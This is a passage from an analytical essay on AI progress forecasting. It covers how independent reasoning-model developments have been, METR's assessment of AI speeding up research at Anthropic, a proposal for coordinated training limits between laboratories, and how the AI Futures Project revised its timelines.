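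Reasoning models come closest to an independent discovery. OpenAI released an early version of its first one, o1, in September 2024 but kept the training method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek worked out its own method and released R1 four months later, which scored slightly higher than OpenAI's early version. But DeepSeek already knew that such a model was possible, as Osokin could have known about integrated circuits in 1962. DeepSeek published its method, so later reasoning models from other companies are not independent discoveries.

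Chinese developers as a group are better described as followers. OpenAI's o3 model had passed Kimi K2 Thinking's score seven months earlier. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so such a short lag suggests that published methods and the example of leading models make up for much of the missing hardware. Copying also produces a steady lag, as it did in Soviet chipmaking.

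Shared knowledge explains only part of why the scores stay close, because companies keep some of what they know secret. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers. If such secrets are valuable and the scores still stay close, competition is probably part of the reason, because a laboratory that falls behind has strong reasons to spend more or release sooner. Public scores also depend on what companies choose to release. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last of them well ahead of Fable 5.2.

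AI companies may start to coordinate their progress deliberately. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits, including that it doesn't reflect the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems. If the companies adopt such limits, similar progress will no longer be a sign that they worked independently.

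### What forecasters use now

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, still uses computation in its model but does not derive the amount needed from the brain. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate how much computation, adjusted for better algorithms, is needed to build an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers. They first based this on METR's time horizons, which measure AI by the length of the programming tasks it can complete. Because nobody knew what length would be enough, they added how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue AI companies earn. They still have to guess what level of measured performance amounts to replacing a person, whereas Kurzweil had to guess how much computation a brain performs.

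Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their dates sharply in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or a factor of 1.7. The forecasters' model had given such a large effect less than a 4% chance by November, even with the most aggressive author's settings (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

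Researchers are now measuring Kurzweil's feedback loop directly instead of inferring it from the shape of a curve, but the cause of the acceleration is still hard to isolate. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computers for their experiments. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. Doubling both doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it only 1.46-fold. After accounting for the extra computation, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

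Evidence about what AI can do is much more relevant to predicting when it will reach a given ability than the price of a calculation is, but the records are short. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a two-year forecast based on one year of data has a typical error about 1.65 times as large as one based on twenty years, even if both trends are equally noisy. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a good deal. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later revised this to 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

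Other forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are predicting different things. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the investor Nathan Benaich, who predicts artificial general intelligence in 2027 without defining it, with a panel of experts and experienced forecasters whose median forecast is 2050. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic.
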